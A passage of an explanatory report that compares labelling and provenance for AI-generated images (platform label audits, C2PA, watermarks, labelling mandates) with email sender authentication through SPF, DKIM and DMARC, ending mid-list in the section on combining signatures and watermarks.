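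Meta, Pinterest and TikTok did not dispute the findings and told Indicator that labelling was a work in progress. Indicator repeated the exercise in spring 2026, creating more than 200 images and videos with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI and posting them on the same five platforms. Every platform except Instagram had improved. The news industry's technical standards body, in IPTC (2026), explains many of the remaining failures.

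| Platform | Share labelled in spring 2026 | Marks it failed to pick up |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% | Meta's |
| Pinterest | 67% | Google's |
| YouTube | About half | Meta's, among others |
| TikTok | About a third | Meta's, among others |
| Instagram | 15 of 105 images (14%) | Apparently all C2PA data, which Google and OpenAI use |

Google and OpenAI record the use of AI in signed C2PA data, while Meta puts a simpler tag in the file's ordinary photo metadata. LinkedIn reads only C2PA data, and Instagram apparently reads only the simpler tag. Pinterest reads both, but could not parse the version of C2PA that Google uses. LinkedIn and Pinterest each recognised images from two of the three toolmakers, which would explain their scores of 67 percent if Indicator used roughly equal numbers of images from each. Meta helps to run the C2PA coalition but did not appear to be adding C2PA data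 to images from its own chatbot.

These failures come more from poor coordination than from technology, and IPTC suggests a simple remedy, which is for toolmakers to write both kinds of mark. A platform that read every mark would then have scored close to 100 percent on this test. But the test was easy, because all the images came from well-known companies that mark their output and the tester was not trying to hide anything. The scores don't measure what share of scam images the platforms would label, which is presumably much lower.

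In August 2026, after the Californian and European rules had taken effect, Indicator and the human rights organisation WITNESS looked for the detection tools that providers now had to offer. They examined 13 companies with enough traffic to fall under the Californian law, including Google, Meta, Midjourney and several makers of AI audio and video. Seven did not appear to have a dedicated public detector. Only one of the detectors they found correctly identified all the images from its own company's generator.

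That is a poor result, given that each company only had to recognise marks it had added itself, which is easier than detecting AI images in general. But the test came within weeks of the deadline, and providers of existing systems had until December to comply with the European rule. Repeating the test in 2027 would be a fairer measure of the laws.

Political campaigns are a test of whether lawful advertisers, who can be found and have something to lose, will label AI content. Fortune's *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (2026) reports that the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks election advertising, had found 220 videos made at least partly with AI for the US midterm elections by 11 October. More than 70 percent did not disclose it. No federal law requires a watermark on AI content, so many of these campaigns may have broken no rule. But the count does show that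 respectable senders will often leave out a label if they can, as the British firms did with email in 2003.

### What labels do to readers

Experiments have given conflicting results on how much a label changes what people believe. In 2024 Altay and Gilardi showed news headlines to almost 5,000 people in the United States and Britain and told some participants that AI had written certain headlines. This label made the headlines seem less accurate and made people less willing to share them, whether the headlines were true or false and whether or not AI had written them. The effect was about a third as large as the effect of labelling a headline "false".

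In a 2025 study with a different result, Gallegos and colleagues gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a public policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They labelled some messages as written by an AI model and some as written by a human policy expert, and left the rest unlabelled. The messages moved opinion by almost 10 percentage points on average. Nearly everyone who saw a label believed it, but the labels had no significant effect on how far people changed their minds, how accurate they thought the message was or whether they meant to share it.

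The two findings are probably compatible. A reader can judge an argument about student athletes regardless of who wrote it, but has to take a headline largely on trust. A photograph offered as proof that something happened is more like the headline. If this explanation is right, labels should have more effect on fake evidence than on AI-written persuasion, although neither experiment tested images.

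A third set of experiments, published by Clark and Lewandowsky in 2026, did use video. Participants watched a deepfake in which someone seemed to confess to a crime or other wrongdoing, and some were warned that it was fake. The warning weakened the video's influence but did not remove it. Even people who believed the warning still relied on the video when they judged the person's guilt. This suggests that a small "AI-generated" notice may not do enough to protect the victim of a deepfake. The remaining influence is less of a problem with a fake celebrity endorsement, because a viewer who hesitates before sending money may save all of it.

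Labels may also affect how people see unlabelled images. In a 2020 study, Pennycook and colleagues attached fact-checkers' warnings to some false headlines but not others. People rated the unmarked false headlines as more accurate than they did when no headline carried a warning, apparently because they assumed those headlines had been checked. This "implied truth effect" disappeared, and even slightly reversed, when the study also marked some true headlines as verified, since readers then had less reason to take a missing warning as approval.

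The size of the effect may be different for AI labels, which tell users that a picture came from AI rather than that a claim is false. But the situation on social media is similar, because platforms label some AI images and miss others without telling users how many they miss. According to IPTC, the social scientist Maurice Jakesch warned after the spring audit that incomplete labelling may have unexpected consequences for online trust.

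### What a missing label is worth

A missing label should not reassure someone if only honest AI images are labelled, because scams then make up a larger share of the unlabelled images. Suppose a platform shows 1,000 images, of which 700 are photographs, 250 are honest AI images and 50 are AI images made by scammers. If the platform labels half of the honest AI images and none of the scams, 875 images remain unlabelled, and the share of scams rises from 5 percent of all images to 5.7 percent of the unlabelled ones. If it labels every honest AI image, 750 remain unlabelled and the share rises to 6.7 percent.

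In general, if *s* is the share of scams among all images, *h* the share of honest AI images and *c* the fraction of honest AI images that carry a label, the scam share among unlabelled images is

*s* / (1 − *hc*).

The rise is much smaller than in the email example, where deleting labelled advertisements raised the fraudulent share from 70 percent to 96 percent. Every message in that example was an advertisement that should have had a label, whereas most unlabelled images are photographs, which don't need one. A missing label is therefore very weak evidence that an image is deceptive, and it gives viewers no reason to feel safer.

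That could change as AI images become more common. Suppose that 900 of the 1,000 images were honest AI images, 50 were scams and 50 were photographs. If every honest AI image were labelled, half of the unlabelled images would be scams. As more honest makers labelled their images, a missing label would become stronger evidence of a scam, but viewers would recognise this only if they knew that the proportions had shifted.

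Labels on honest AI images also help platforms find scams, even if scammers label nothing. With the original numbers, suppose that a platform runs a detector that catches 90 percent of AI images and wrongly flags 5 percent of photographs, rates chosen only for illustration. Without labels, it flags 45 scams, 225 honest AI images and 35 photographs. A moderator who reviews all 305 finds a scam in about one of every seven. If every honest AI image has a label, the moderator can set those aside and review the remaining 80, more than half of which are scams.

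Scammers could respond by labelling their own images to avoid review, but their victims would then see the label. The rule can serve this purpose even if dishonest people ignore it, as long as honest people mostly obey it and the platform reads their marks. At the labelling rates Indicator measured, the moderator would still have to review many harmless images.

### The argument over mandates

Critics have long pointed out that the people who most need watching will not obey a requirement to mark images. Sharadin (2023), a philosopher, compares it to a law requiring homemade banknotes to say that they are homemade. If anyone can remove the words and nobody can then tell the notes from real ones, the law gives no reason to trust an unmarked note. On this view, a missing watermark shows only that the image did not come from a particular company's marked generator. Sharadin would rather teach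 the public to trust only pictures from sources they know.

EFF, a digital rights group, adds that a watermark has to survive attack by someone who knows it is there, which is much harder than surviving an ordinary crop or resize. It also warns that if a detection tool is public, a forger can keep editing an image until the tool no longer finds the mark. If the tool is secret, people have to send their pictures, some of them private, to the company that made the watermark, and platforms cannot easily check everything users post. California's original rules required free public access to detection tools through uploads, web addresses and automated requests. Automated requests let a newspaper check photographs in bulk, but they also let a forger test many edits quickly.

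*Why AI-Generated Content Labeling Mandates Fall Short* (Lisinska and Castro, 2024), a report from the Center for Data Innovation, argues that mandates also use the wrong category. People can lie with an ordinary photo editor, and an AI-made picture can be harmless or accurate. A label based on how content was made may lead readers to distrust accurate content and trust misleading content that lacks the label. Goldman made much the same complaint about "ADV:". The headline experiment supports the concern about distrust, since the label made true headlines less believable too.

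Lisinska and Castro propose voluntary labels for all content, whether or not AI made it, together with laws aimed at specific harms. Campaigns, for instance, would have to disclose materially deceptive media about a candidate even if no AI was involved. Their strongest argument is that people may believe a harmful fake that has lost its label, whereas a harmless picture that loses one does little damage. In favour of signed camera images, EFF similarly argues that publishers want to keep a signature that helps to show their pictures are real, while someone spreading a fake wants to remove its watermark. But EFF warns that most cameras would not produce signed images, so a missing signature would prove nothing either.

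The proposal also has a weakness, because the platforms were already labelling voluntarily when they labelled a third of Indicator's posts. David Evan Harris, who helped write the Californian law, told Indicator that the spring results showed that the companies' voluntary commitments "cannot be taken seriously". The companies had the necessary standard and, by most accounts, the engineers, but they lacked a strong reason to make their systems work together, which a daily fine may provide.

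A mandate can fail in the same way if nobody checks the results. Nemecek, Jiang and Ayday (2025), in *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance*, argue that companies can satisfy vague rules with weak watermarks while taking credit for being responsible. Neither the Californian nor the European law sets a numerical threshold for how well a mark must survive editing. A company also has a commercial reason not to mark its images too effectively if users can switch to a competitor that doesn't mark them. The three computer scientists want public tests of how well each mark survives, outside auditors and real penalties, so their criticism is an argument for a stricter mandate. Indicator's search in August for 13 companies' detectors supports that criticism.

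Some people who defend labelling do not expect it to stop fraud. The European Commission names fraud and impersonation among the risks it wants to reduce, but it also lists researchers, news organisations, platforms and artists as beneficiaries. Researchers need labels to measure how much AI content is circulating and how it spreads. AI developers need them too because, as Nemecek and colleagues mention, models trained on too much AI-generated material can deteriorate. Both uses still work when a fair number of labels are missing, provided that researchers know roughly how many.

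CEPA's commentary is sceptical of watermarks on text but makes a stronger case for marking realistic pictures and recordings. A watermark on a student's essay cannot show whether AI wrote it or only corrected the English. A fabricated photograph misleads people into thinking an event took place, so knowing that a machine produced it is directly useful. Even EFF accepts that watermarks may help people understand images that others have shared without meaning to deceive. For example, a satirical picture may lose its caption as people repost it, but nobody has a motive to remove the watermark.

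Some people want to see less AI-generated material, whether or not it is deceptive. Pinterest and TikTok each introduced a setting for this in late 2025. It does for AI images what Commissioner Leibowitz wanted "ADV:" to do for email, which was to let people sort a lawful but often unwelcome kind of content for themselves. To the extent that such a setting relies on labels, the spring audit suggests it would remove roughly two-thirds of the images made with the big toolmakers' products on Pinterest and a third on TikTok. A Pinterest user who wanted fewer AI pictures of kitchens would probably notice the difference, but the setting wouldn't help a user worried about fraud if the scammers' pictures were among those that remained.

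## Authenticating who sent an email

A label shows readers what kind of message they have received, while sender authentication checks whether the message comes from the internet domain in its sender's address, such as bank.example in "security@bank.example". The bank publishes information about its mail, which mailbox providers use to recognise mail that isn't the bank's.

Email now has three main standards for authenticating senders. SPF checks which server a message came from, DKIM checks a signature on the message, and DMARC checks whether either result applies to the sender the reader sees. All three rely on the Domain Name System (DNS), the public directory that computers use to find the machine behind a domain name. Normally only a domain's owner can change its DNS entries, so a mailbox provider can treat those entries as the owner's instructions.

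### A list of servers and a signature

The Sender Policy Framework (SPF) lets the owner of a domain list the servers that may send its mail. Kitterman (2014), in *Sender Policy Framework (SPF) for Authorizing Use of Domains in Email*, sets out the current version. A bank with two mail servers might publish this line in the DNS:

`v=spf1 ip4:192.0.2.1 ip4:192.0.2.129 -all`

The line gives the version of SPF and the IP addresses of the two servers. The ending "-all" means that no other server has permission. An owner who isn't sure the list is complete can write "~all" instead, which means that other servers probably lack permission. A domain that never sends email can publish "v=spf1 -all", which means that no server has permission.

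The receiving server checks the sender when the sending server gives the message's return address, in the MAIL FROM step of the SMTP exchange. It takes the domain from that address, looks up the domain's list and compares it with the connecting machine's IP address. If the IP address is missing from a list that ends in "-all", the receiving server can refuse the message before any of its text arrives, which is earlier than a filter that looks for "ADV:" can act.

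SPF checks the return address on the envelope, which few readers see. A fraudster can put their own domain there, authorise their own server to use it and still write a bank's name in the "From:" line. Kitterman warns that a user told that such a message has passed a check might feel safer than they should.

DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM) attaches a digital signature to the message. It works in four steps, which Crocker, Hansen and Kucherawy (2011), in *DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM) Signatures*, describe in detail:

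1. The domain's owner creates a pair of matching keys, keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key in the DNS.
2. The sending server computes a hash of the message, a short code that changes if anyone alters the text, and signs it with the private key.
3. It adds the signature to the message's header, along with the name of the signing domain.
4. The receiving server fetches the public key from that domain, checks the signature and computes the hash again to see whether it still matches.

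A valid DKIM signature shows that someone with the domain's private key signed the message and that the signed parts have not changed since. It doesn't show that the message is honest, or even that the signing domain has any connection with the apparent author. Crocker and colleagues deliberately separated the signer from the author. For example, a company that wants an advertising agency to send its newsletter can give the agency its own key for a limited time.

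DKIM also doesn't need a certificate authority, a company that vouches for other people's identities, so anyone with a domain can publish a key and start signing. Crocker and colleagues wanted strangers to still be able to email each other without an introduction. This design made DKIM easy for both banks and fraudsters to adopt.

### Matching the visible sender

SPF and DKIM can each confirm a domain that the reader never sees. DMARC ties their results to the "From:" line. Under the current rule, set out in *Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)* (Herr and Levine, 2026), a message passes DMARC if it passes SPF or DKIM for a domain that matches the one in the "From:" line.

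The standard's term for this match is alignment. The two domains must be identical under strict alignment, but under relaxed alignment they only need to belong to the same organisation. For example, a signature from mail.bank.example would match a "From:" address at news.bank.example under relaxed alignment. The domain's owner chooses which to use, and nearly all owners have found relaxed alignment sufficient.

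The owner also publishes a policy in the DNS, under a name that begins with "_dmarc". It tells receivers what the owner thinks of mail that uses the domain but fails the check:

- **none**: the owner expresses no preference, and receivers treat the message as they otherwise would.
- **quarantine**: the owner considers the message suspicious, and a receiver will typically put it in the spam folder.
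- **reject**: the owner considers the failure a clear sign that someone is misusing the domain, and asks receivers to refuse the message.

These are requests, since the receiver makes the final decision. Herr and Levine even tell receivers not to refuse a message solely because the policy is "reject". Receivers should look for other evidence, such as the domain's usual sending patterns, and treat the policy as "quarantine" if they have none.

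"None" is useful because the owner can still ask receivers for regular reports on all the mail that uses the domain, including mail that fails. A large organisation often discovers from these reports that it has forgotten a server or that a department has hired an outside company to send invoices. It can then correct these mistakes, which may take many months, before it asks receivers to refuse mail that fails.

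### One forged message and one look-alike

Suppose a fraudster owns the domain offers.example and wants to impersonate a bank that has published a "reject" policy for bank.example. The fraudster lists their own server in an SPF entry for offers.example, publishes a DKIM key for the same domain, and sends a message with the header "From: security@bank.example".

The fraudster's server connects and gives a return address at offers.example. The receiving server looks up the SPF list for offers.example and finds the connecting machine on it, so SPF passes. The message carries a valid signature from offers.example, so DKIM passes too. The receiving server then reads the "From:" line, which names bank.example, looks up that domain's policy and compares bank.example with the domain that passed the two checks. Neither pass was for bank.example or anything belonging to it, so the message fails DMARC,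 and a receiver that follows the bank's policy refuses it.

The fraudster tries again with a newly registered domain, bank-alerts.example, and this time uses it in the return address, the signature and the "From:" line. Every check passes because the message does come from bank-alerts.example.

| Message | Domain in the "From:" line | Domain that passes SPF and DKIM | Aligned? | DMARC result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
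| The bank's own email | bank.example | bank.example | Yes | Pass |
| The forgery | bank.example | offers.example | No | Fail |
| The look-alike | bank-alerts.example | bank-alerts.example | Yes | Pass |

Herr and Levine say that DMARC does not cover look-alike domains or false display names, where the fraudster writes "Your Bank" in front of an unrelated address. They also warn that a DMARC pass implies no judgement about the message or the domain's owner, and that receivers may still refuse a message that passes.

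DMARC can stop strangers from sending email under a bank's exact domain, but it doesn't show recipients which domain belongs to the bank. It therefore doesn't help someone who doesn't know whether their bank uses bank.example or bank-alerts.example.

### Spammers who authenticated early

Spammers soon realised they could authenticate their own domains. The security company CipherTrust analysed email that its business customers received between May and August 2004, when SPF was about a year old. It found that 34 percent more spam than legitimate email passed SPF, according to *Spammers Are Also Adopting SPF Standard* (2004). A spam message was three times as likely to pass the check as to fail it.

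A year later MX Logic (2005), another security company, examined 17.7 million messages from one week in June. Only 9 percent came from domains with an SPF entry, and 84 percent of those came from domains that sent spam. The company's chief technology officer, Scott Chasin, thought spammers wanted their messages to look more legitimate. Microsoft had also announced that Hotmail would show a notice on messages that lacked an entry for Sender ID, a related standard. Spammers could avoid the notice by publishing an entry.

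Both companies sold spam filters, so they had a commercial interest in showing that a free standard would not be enough. But CipherTrust had built the SPF check into its own product, as one of more than a thousand signals, and recommended that its customers adopt SPF because it was effective against forgery.

Neither set of numbers shows that SPF had failed. In CipherTrust's figures, 134 spam messages passed for every 100 legitimate ones, so about 57 percent of the mail that passed was spam, compared with the 73 percent that MessageLabs reported for email in general in 2004. The two companies counted different mail, but a pass may have been slight evidence that a message was legitimate. MX Logic's 84 percent is hard to interpret without knowing how much of its whole sample was spam.

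The engineers who supported SPF objected that the studies had tested it for the wrong thing. Bissex (2004), a web developer writing on the SPF discussion list, replied that SPF was designed to expose forgery, not to identify legitimate email, and that nobody had expected all spam to fail it. He argued that a failure remains an "excellent" sign of a forged address, however much spam passes.

A failed check is strong evidence of spam only if legitimate senders rarely fail, and CipherTrust's announcement does not include their failure rate. If 134 spam messages passed and spam was three times as likely to pass as to fail, about 45 spam messages failed. If 5 legitimate messages also failed, perhaps because of mistakes in the senders' lists, 90 percent of the failures would be spam. With 45 legitimate failures, the figure would be only 50 percent.

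In 2011, Mori, Takahashi and colleagues at the Japanese telecoms company NTT confirmed that spammers used SPF widely. Their paper, *How is E-mail Sender Authentication Used and Misused?*, found SPF entries for 37 percent of about 66,000 domains on a public blocklist and 21 percent of about 45,000 domains that had sent almost nothing but spam to one company's network. The figure for the world's 500 most popular websites was 58 percent.

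Some spammers authorised every IP address on the internet to send mail for their domain, presumably so that mail from any infected home computer would pass authentication. Others listed servers that sent only legitimate mail, many of them belonging to popular webmail services. Mori and colleagues thought these spammers wanted to make their domains look respectable.

These figures also show that a receiver could learn little from a missing entry. In 2011, 42 percent of the top websites had no SPF entry, compared with 63 to 79 percent of the spamming domains. Spamming domains were therefore only 1.5 to 1.9 times as likely to lack one. A provider that refused all mail from domains without SPF would have lost mail from many well-known companies and still accepted mail from at least a fifth of the spamming domains.

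### From a government plan to a Gmail rule

The US government came close to making authentication compulsory in 2004. Congress had asked the Federal Trade Commission to plan a national Do Not Email registry, modelled on the successful list of phone numbers that telemarketers may not call. The Commission advised against it because spammers could use the registry as a directory of working addresses, and investigators would be unable to identify those who did. The publisher of *Consumer Reports* said that if marketers received such a list, it would "emphatically" tell its 42 million subscribers not to sign up.

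The commissioners voted 5–0 to issue the report, which called for authentication instead (FTC, 2004). They believed the underlying problem was spammers' anonymity, which protected them from both filters and the law. A lawyer for AOL had testified that up to 90 percent of spam contained false header or routing information. If an email's domain name were reliable, investigators could demand records from the company that hosted the account. The customer's name might be false, but the payment details and IP address often provided a lead.

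At the time, companies were backing different methods. AOL favoured SPF, which checked the return address on the envelope. Microsoft's Caller ID for Email checked the visible "From:" line, and Yahoo's proposal, DomainKeys, the forerunner of DKIM, used signatures. Nobody had tested any of them widely. One witness expected authentication to cover all email within a year, while an engineer at Comcast thought that even smaller systems might have to wait two years or more for a solid solution. Small internet providers feared the cost of supporting several standards at once.

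The Commission drew up a four-step plan:

1. Hold a two-day summit in autumn 2004 to encourage companies to test and adopt a standard.
2. If no single standard emerged in reasonable time, convene a federal committee to help choose one.
3. If necessary, make that standard compulsory.
4. Study whether authentication had substantially reduced spam, and reconsider the registry if it had not.

It preferred to let the market act first. One academic had warned that governments that write a particular technology into law often choose badly and can't change the law quickly enough. This caution was reasonable, since the eventual solution combined ideas from all three camps. SPF and DKIM both stayed in use, and DMARC added the check on the visible sender that Microsoft had wanted.

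But adoption of SPF was slow, although optimists in 2004 had expected to finish within a year. *Lazy Gatekeepers* (Czybik, Horlboge and Rieck, 2023) collects earlier surveys, which found that about 37 percent of the million most popular domains had an SPF entry in 2014, eleven years after the standard was introduced, and 54 percent had a valid one in 2022. In the paper's own survey, from early 2023, the share was 60 percent.

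Incentives probably explain much of the delay. A company gained little by authenticating its mail while receivers still accepted unauthenticated mail, and receivers could not refuse unauthenticated mail while so many honest companies sent it. A large mailbox provider could end this stalemate by announcing that it would stop accepting such mail, provided it had enough users that senders would fix their systems rather than lose the ability to reach them.

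Gmail introduced its authentication requirements in stages. In 2022 it began to require some form of authentication for all mail sent to its users. Kumaran (2023), a Gmail product manager, reported in *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox* that the number of unauthenticated messages users received then fell by 75 percent. Kumaran also announced stricter rules for bulk senders from February 2024, a change Yahoo supported.

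Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ* defines a bulk sender as anyone who sends close to 5,000 messages or more to personal Gmail accounts within 24 hours. Bulk senders must set up both SPF and DKIM, and at least one of them must align with the "From:" line. They must also publish a DMARC policy, let people unsubscribe from marketing with one click and keep the share of messages that users report as spam below 0.3 percent. Gmail introduced penalties gradually and stepped up enforcement in November 2025, with temporary and permanent rejections of mail that broke the rules.

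Senders responded quickly. Valimail's *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter* reports that 2.5 million domains added authentication or a DMARC policy in the first sixty days of 2024. Google later announced that unauthenticated messages to Gmail users had fallen by 65 percent, that senders had sent 265 billion fewer of them in 2024, and that 50 percent more bulk senders were following good security practice.

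If the 65 percent and the 265 billion describe the same change, the number of unauthenticated messages Gmail received fell from about 408 billion a year to about 143 billion. If this fall was in addition to the earlier 75 percent fall, unauthenticated mail had dropped to about 9 percent of its original level. Two decades of encouragement had achieved far less, although they had produced the standards and given many senders time to learn them.

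These are Google's own figures, and they count unauthenticated messages, not fraudulent ones. The number falls when a fraudster gives up, but also when a legitimate business sets up DKIM or a spammer authenticates a new domain, so it doesn't show whether authentication reduces fraud. Kumaran put the unwanted email that Gmail blocked at nearly 15 billion messages a day, or about 5.5 trillion a year. Even if all of the 265 billion messages had been spam, they would have amounted to about 5 percent of that.

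The rule succeeded where the "ADV:" laws failed partly because a mailbox provider can punish offenders without finding them. Missouri could not deliver court papers to the spammers it sued, but Gmail can refuse a message from anyone, anywhere, within seconds. Honest senders also wanted to authenticate their mail once delivery depended on it, whereas an "ADV:" label made people less likely to read a marketer's message.

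### Domains with weak settings

A domain can take part in these systems without protecting itself much. Czybik and colleagues examined more than 12 million domains and found SPF entries for 56.5 percent. Of those entries, 2.9 percent had errors or rules that did nothing. More seriously, 34.7 percent of the domains allowed more than 100,000 IP addresses to send their mail, far more than almost any organisation needs.

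Owners tend to write such broad lists because they fear losing their own mail. SPF also lets them include another organisation's entire list with a single term, which is convenient for a small firm that rents its email service from a large company. But a fraudster who can send mail from any machine on that list can pass SPF for the firm's domain. If the "From:" line also gives the firm's domain, the message passes DMARC as well. Czybik and colleagues showed that these loose settings made it easier to forge senders.

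They also emailed 111,951 operators whose entries had faults. Two weeks later, the operators had corrected 3.3 percent of the entries. The operators may have corrected more later, but a polite warning has less effect than Gmail's threat to refuse mail.

DMARC has a similar weakness. Gmail requires bulk senders to publish a DMARC policy, but the policy can be "none". Valimail reports that most email marketers chose "none" in a rush to comply, and that most also didn't ask for reports, which are the main reason to choose "none". Valimail sells DMARC services and gives no percentage, but its account is plausible because "none" was the easiest way to satisfy the rule.

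A domain that stays at "none" still benefits, because receivers can tell its real mail from forgeries and may count a failed check against a message, even though the owner has not asked them to act on the failure. In the earlier example, if the bank's policy had been "none", the forged message would still have failed DMARC, but what happened to it would have depended entirely on the receiver's other filters.

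Gmail requires bulk senders to authenticate their own mail, but it doesn't require them to ask email providers to refuse mail that forges their domain. Adoption figures that count DMARC records without checking the policy therefore overstate how many domains have this protection.

### Forwarding, mailing lists and small senders

Authentication also blocks some legitimate mail. A graduate might give their bank the address jones@alumni.example.edu, which the university forwards to a personal mailbox. The forwarded message comes from the university's server, which is not on the bank's SPF list, so SPF fails unless the university has rewritten the return address. A DKIM signature usually remains valid because the university forwards the message unchanged. Herr and Levine therefore require domains with a "reject" policy to sign their mail with DKIM rather than rely on SPF alone.

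Mailing lists, which send each member's message to all the others, cause more trouble. Many add a footer or a tag in the subject line, which can break the DKIM signature. The message also comes from the list's server, so neither check passes for the author's domain. If that domain has a "reject" policy, other members' providers may refuse the message. The list's software then treats those members' addresses as invalid and unsubscribes them.

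Mailing list operators have adapted to DMARC, which is meant to make the "From:" line trustworthy, by rewriting that line. Some put the list's own address there, and others turn "bob@example.com" into something like "bob=example.com@user.somelist.example". The message then passes DMARC, but the reader no longer sees the author's real address.

Engineers have spent a decade looking for a better way to authenticate forwarded email. The best-known attempt is the Authenticated Received Chain (ARC), which lets a forwarder record that a message passed authentication checks when it arrived. Herr and Levine wrote in May 2026 that neither ARC nor any alternative had become widely used. Google exempts forwarded and mailing-list messages from its alignment rule, but asks for ARC headers on them.

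Herr and Levine advise domains whose users post to mailing lists not to publish "reject". They say an owner who wants to do so anyway should first spend at least a month at "none" and another at "quarantine", and compare the results. They expect little from this advice, since few receivers make allowances for forwarded mail and few organisations consider how their policy affects their own users. Their document is the official specification, which the internet's main standards body adopted on 20 May 2026, according to *IETF Publishes Updated DMARC Specification* (2026).

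Small senders may not know that their mail is failing authentication or how to fix it. MX Logic warned in 2005 that imposing a standard before most senders had adopted it would be unfair to many legitimate senders. Mori and colleagues found that receivers who followed the policies of legitimate domains would reject or mark as possible spam a "non-negligible" volume of legitimate mail.

Most small organisations send fewer than Gmail's threshold of 5,000 messages a day, so they need some form of authentication but don't have to meet the full set of rules. However, a sender who reaches the threshold even once is permanently classed as a bulk sender, and mail from all parts of a domain counts together. A charity that emails all its supporters once, after a flood, could face the same rules as a retailer. Google provides a tool that shows senders which requirements they fail, and its error messages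 identify the problem, which makes mistakes easier to correct. But neither Google nor Valimail reports how much legitimate mail the new rules have stopped.

### A name that can earn a reputation

Authentication has been most useful in helping providers then decide which domains to trust. Suppose a provider receives 50,000 messages a day with bank.example in the "From:" line, 10,000 from the bank and 40,000 from fraudsters. Without authentication, the bank's domain appears to be the source of them all, and four out of five are fraudulent. Blocking the domain would keep the bank's customers from getting their statements, while trusting it because the bank is respectable would let the fraud through.

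Once the bank authenticates all its mail, the provider can tell the bank's messages from forgeries. The 10,000 genuine messages pass and build a good record for bank.example. The 40,000 forgeries fail, and Herr and Levine note that they should then not affect the bank's reputation. The provider can treat them as mail from an unknown sender who has also used someone else's name.

Providers could already keep records on IP addresses, but an address is a poor guide to who is responsible. An infected home computer gives a spammer a new address, and a company that changes its email service may inherit an address with a bad history. Kitterman expects a domain's reputation to be more accurate because domains tend to stay with the same owner for longer. A company can also keep its domain and its good record when it changes email services.

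Gmail's limit on spam complaints depends on authentication. For a sender of 5,000 messages a day, the 0.3 percent limit is just 15 complaints. If anyone could forge the sender's domain, a rival or a careless spammer could easily use up that allowance. Authentication lets Gmail count only complaints about mail that the domain actually sent.

A spammer who publishes an SPF entry passes the check, but every message then adds to the history of a domain the spammer controls, and a provider can refuse mail from that domain next time. The spammer can register another domain (Kitterman mentions "disposable domain names"), so providers also have to decide how far to trust a domain with no history.

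In the earlier example, the message from bank-alerts.example passed every check, but it still reached the provider with a reliable domain name that the provider had never seen before. The provider can slow mail from such a domain, examine it more closely or wait for the first complaints. It could not safely do any of these to a forger using the bank's name.

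## Authenticating where an image came from

Every email lists a sender, truthfully or not, that a mailbox provider can check, but an image file doesn't have to include any information about its source. The closest equivalent to DKIM for images is the C2PA standard, which lets a camera, an AI service or an editing program add a signed statement about where a file came from.

An AI company can use a signature to state that its model made a picture, as the labelling laws encourage, and a camera can use one to record that it took a photograph. As EFF noted, honest publishers have a reason to keep such a signature. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft study of these methods, calls "certifying reality itself" a priority. It adds that a signature on the original is the only trustworthy defence when someone dismisses a genuine photograph as AI.

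### From the camera to the validator

Suppose a press photographer takes a picture of a flooded street with a camera that supports C2PA. The technical specification, C2PA's *Content Credentials*, describes what happens next:

1. The camera writes a set of assertions, which are statements about the picture, such as which device took it.
2. It computes a hash of the file and adds it to the assertions. This "hard binding" ties the statements to one exact file.
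3. It lists the assertions in a claim and signs the claim with a private key.
4. It packs the assertions, the claim and the signature into a manifest and embeds the manifest in the image file.
5. Later, a program called a validator checks the signature and the certificate behind it, computes the hash again and compares the two.

In the certificate, a certificate authority states that the key belongs to a particular product. Secure websites use the same technology (C2PA, 2025). Since January 2024 the coalition has kept its own trust list of approved authorities, which C2PA says all validators must recognise. Unlike DKIM, which is open to anyone with a domain, C2PA can reject a fraudster's homemade certificate. But the list also gives a coalition of large companies influence over whose signatures are trusted.

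If the photographer's editor crops the picture in a program that supports C2PA, the program adds a second manifest and keeps the first. A collage can carry a manifest for each source image. A validator usually can't recheck those sources, because the finished file doesn't contain them in full, so it relies on the editing program's record of the check it made when it imported them. If the editor uses a program that ignores C2PA, the file has no record of the crop, and whoever signs the file next implicitly vouches for the crop.

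A valid manifest shows that a signer on the trust list made these statements and that nobody has since changed the protected data. C2PA says that it doesn't judge whether the statements are true. If a film crew flooded a street, the camera would still sign a photograph of it.

### Losing the manifest

The newspaper uploads the flood picture to its website, which shrinks it to load faster on phones. Shrinking changes the data, so the hash no longer matches. The software may also discard the manifest with the rest of the file's metadata. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) lists uploads, downloads, resizing, screenshots and changes of file format among the causes of this loss.

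If the manifest survives but the hash doesn't match, a validator reports that the file has changed, even though the picture appears unchanged to a reader. If the manifest disappears, the picture looks like any other unsigned image. Mailing lists damage DKIM signatures in similar ways, but most email never passes through one, whereas websites routinely process images.

IPTC's *About Metawatch* describes a monthly survey of photographs on news sites. In September 2026, 89 percent of the images it sampled had no embedded metadata, compared with 80 percent in a 2018 study by IMATAG that sampled pages differently. Some of these files may never have had metadata, but news photographs normally start out with a caption and a credit, so publishers and their software probably removed much of it.

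A watermark can survive this treatment because it is part of the picture. The toolmaker hides an identifier in the pixels and stores a copy of the manifest in an online database. If the file later loses its manifest, a detector reads the identifier and a validator uses it to find the stored copy. SynthID, Google DeepMind's watermark, is of a type that can carry such data, but OpenAI uses it simply to show that an image came from OpenAI.

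Good watermarks withstand ordinary handling. Nemecek, He and colleagues (2026), in *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking*, used Meta's Pixel Seal tool to put a 256-bit mark into 500 AI-generated images. They counted the mark as present if the detector recovered at least three-quarters of the bits. An unmarked image should match about half the bits by chance, and almost never three-quarters. They then compressed the images, cropped them and simulated the quality loss of a screenshot shared on social media. Their check still classified every copy correctly, which required the mark to survive.

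Watermarks do much worse against people who want to remove them. Nemecek and colleagues cite a 2024 competition whose winning entry removed several kinds of watermark with little visible damage to the images. They also cite a proof that generative AI can remove a broad class of watermarks. Young and colleagues expect sophisticated attackers to defeat even the best ones. They criticise California for requiring disclosures to be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove", arguing that nobody knows how to make such a disclosure. The law requires this only to the extent that it is technically feasible, though.

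### Combining signatures and watermarks

Microsoft helped to found C2PA, so its study has some authority when it finds fault with the standard. Young and colleagues considered three methods together: a signed manifest, a watermark, and a fingerprint, which is a code computed from the image's appearance that stays much the same after small changes. They worked out 60 combinations of results that a validator might get when it looks for all three, allowing for errors and attacks. Only two situations gave high confidence:

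- The file has a valid manifest, and the hash matches.
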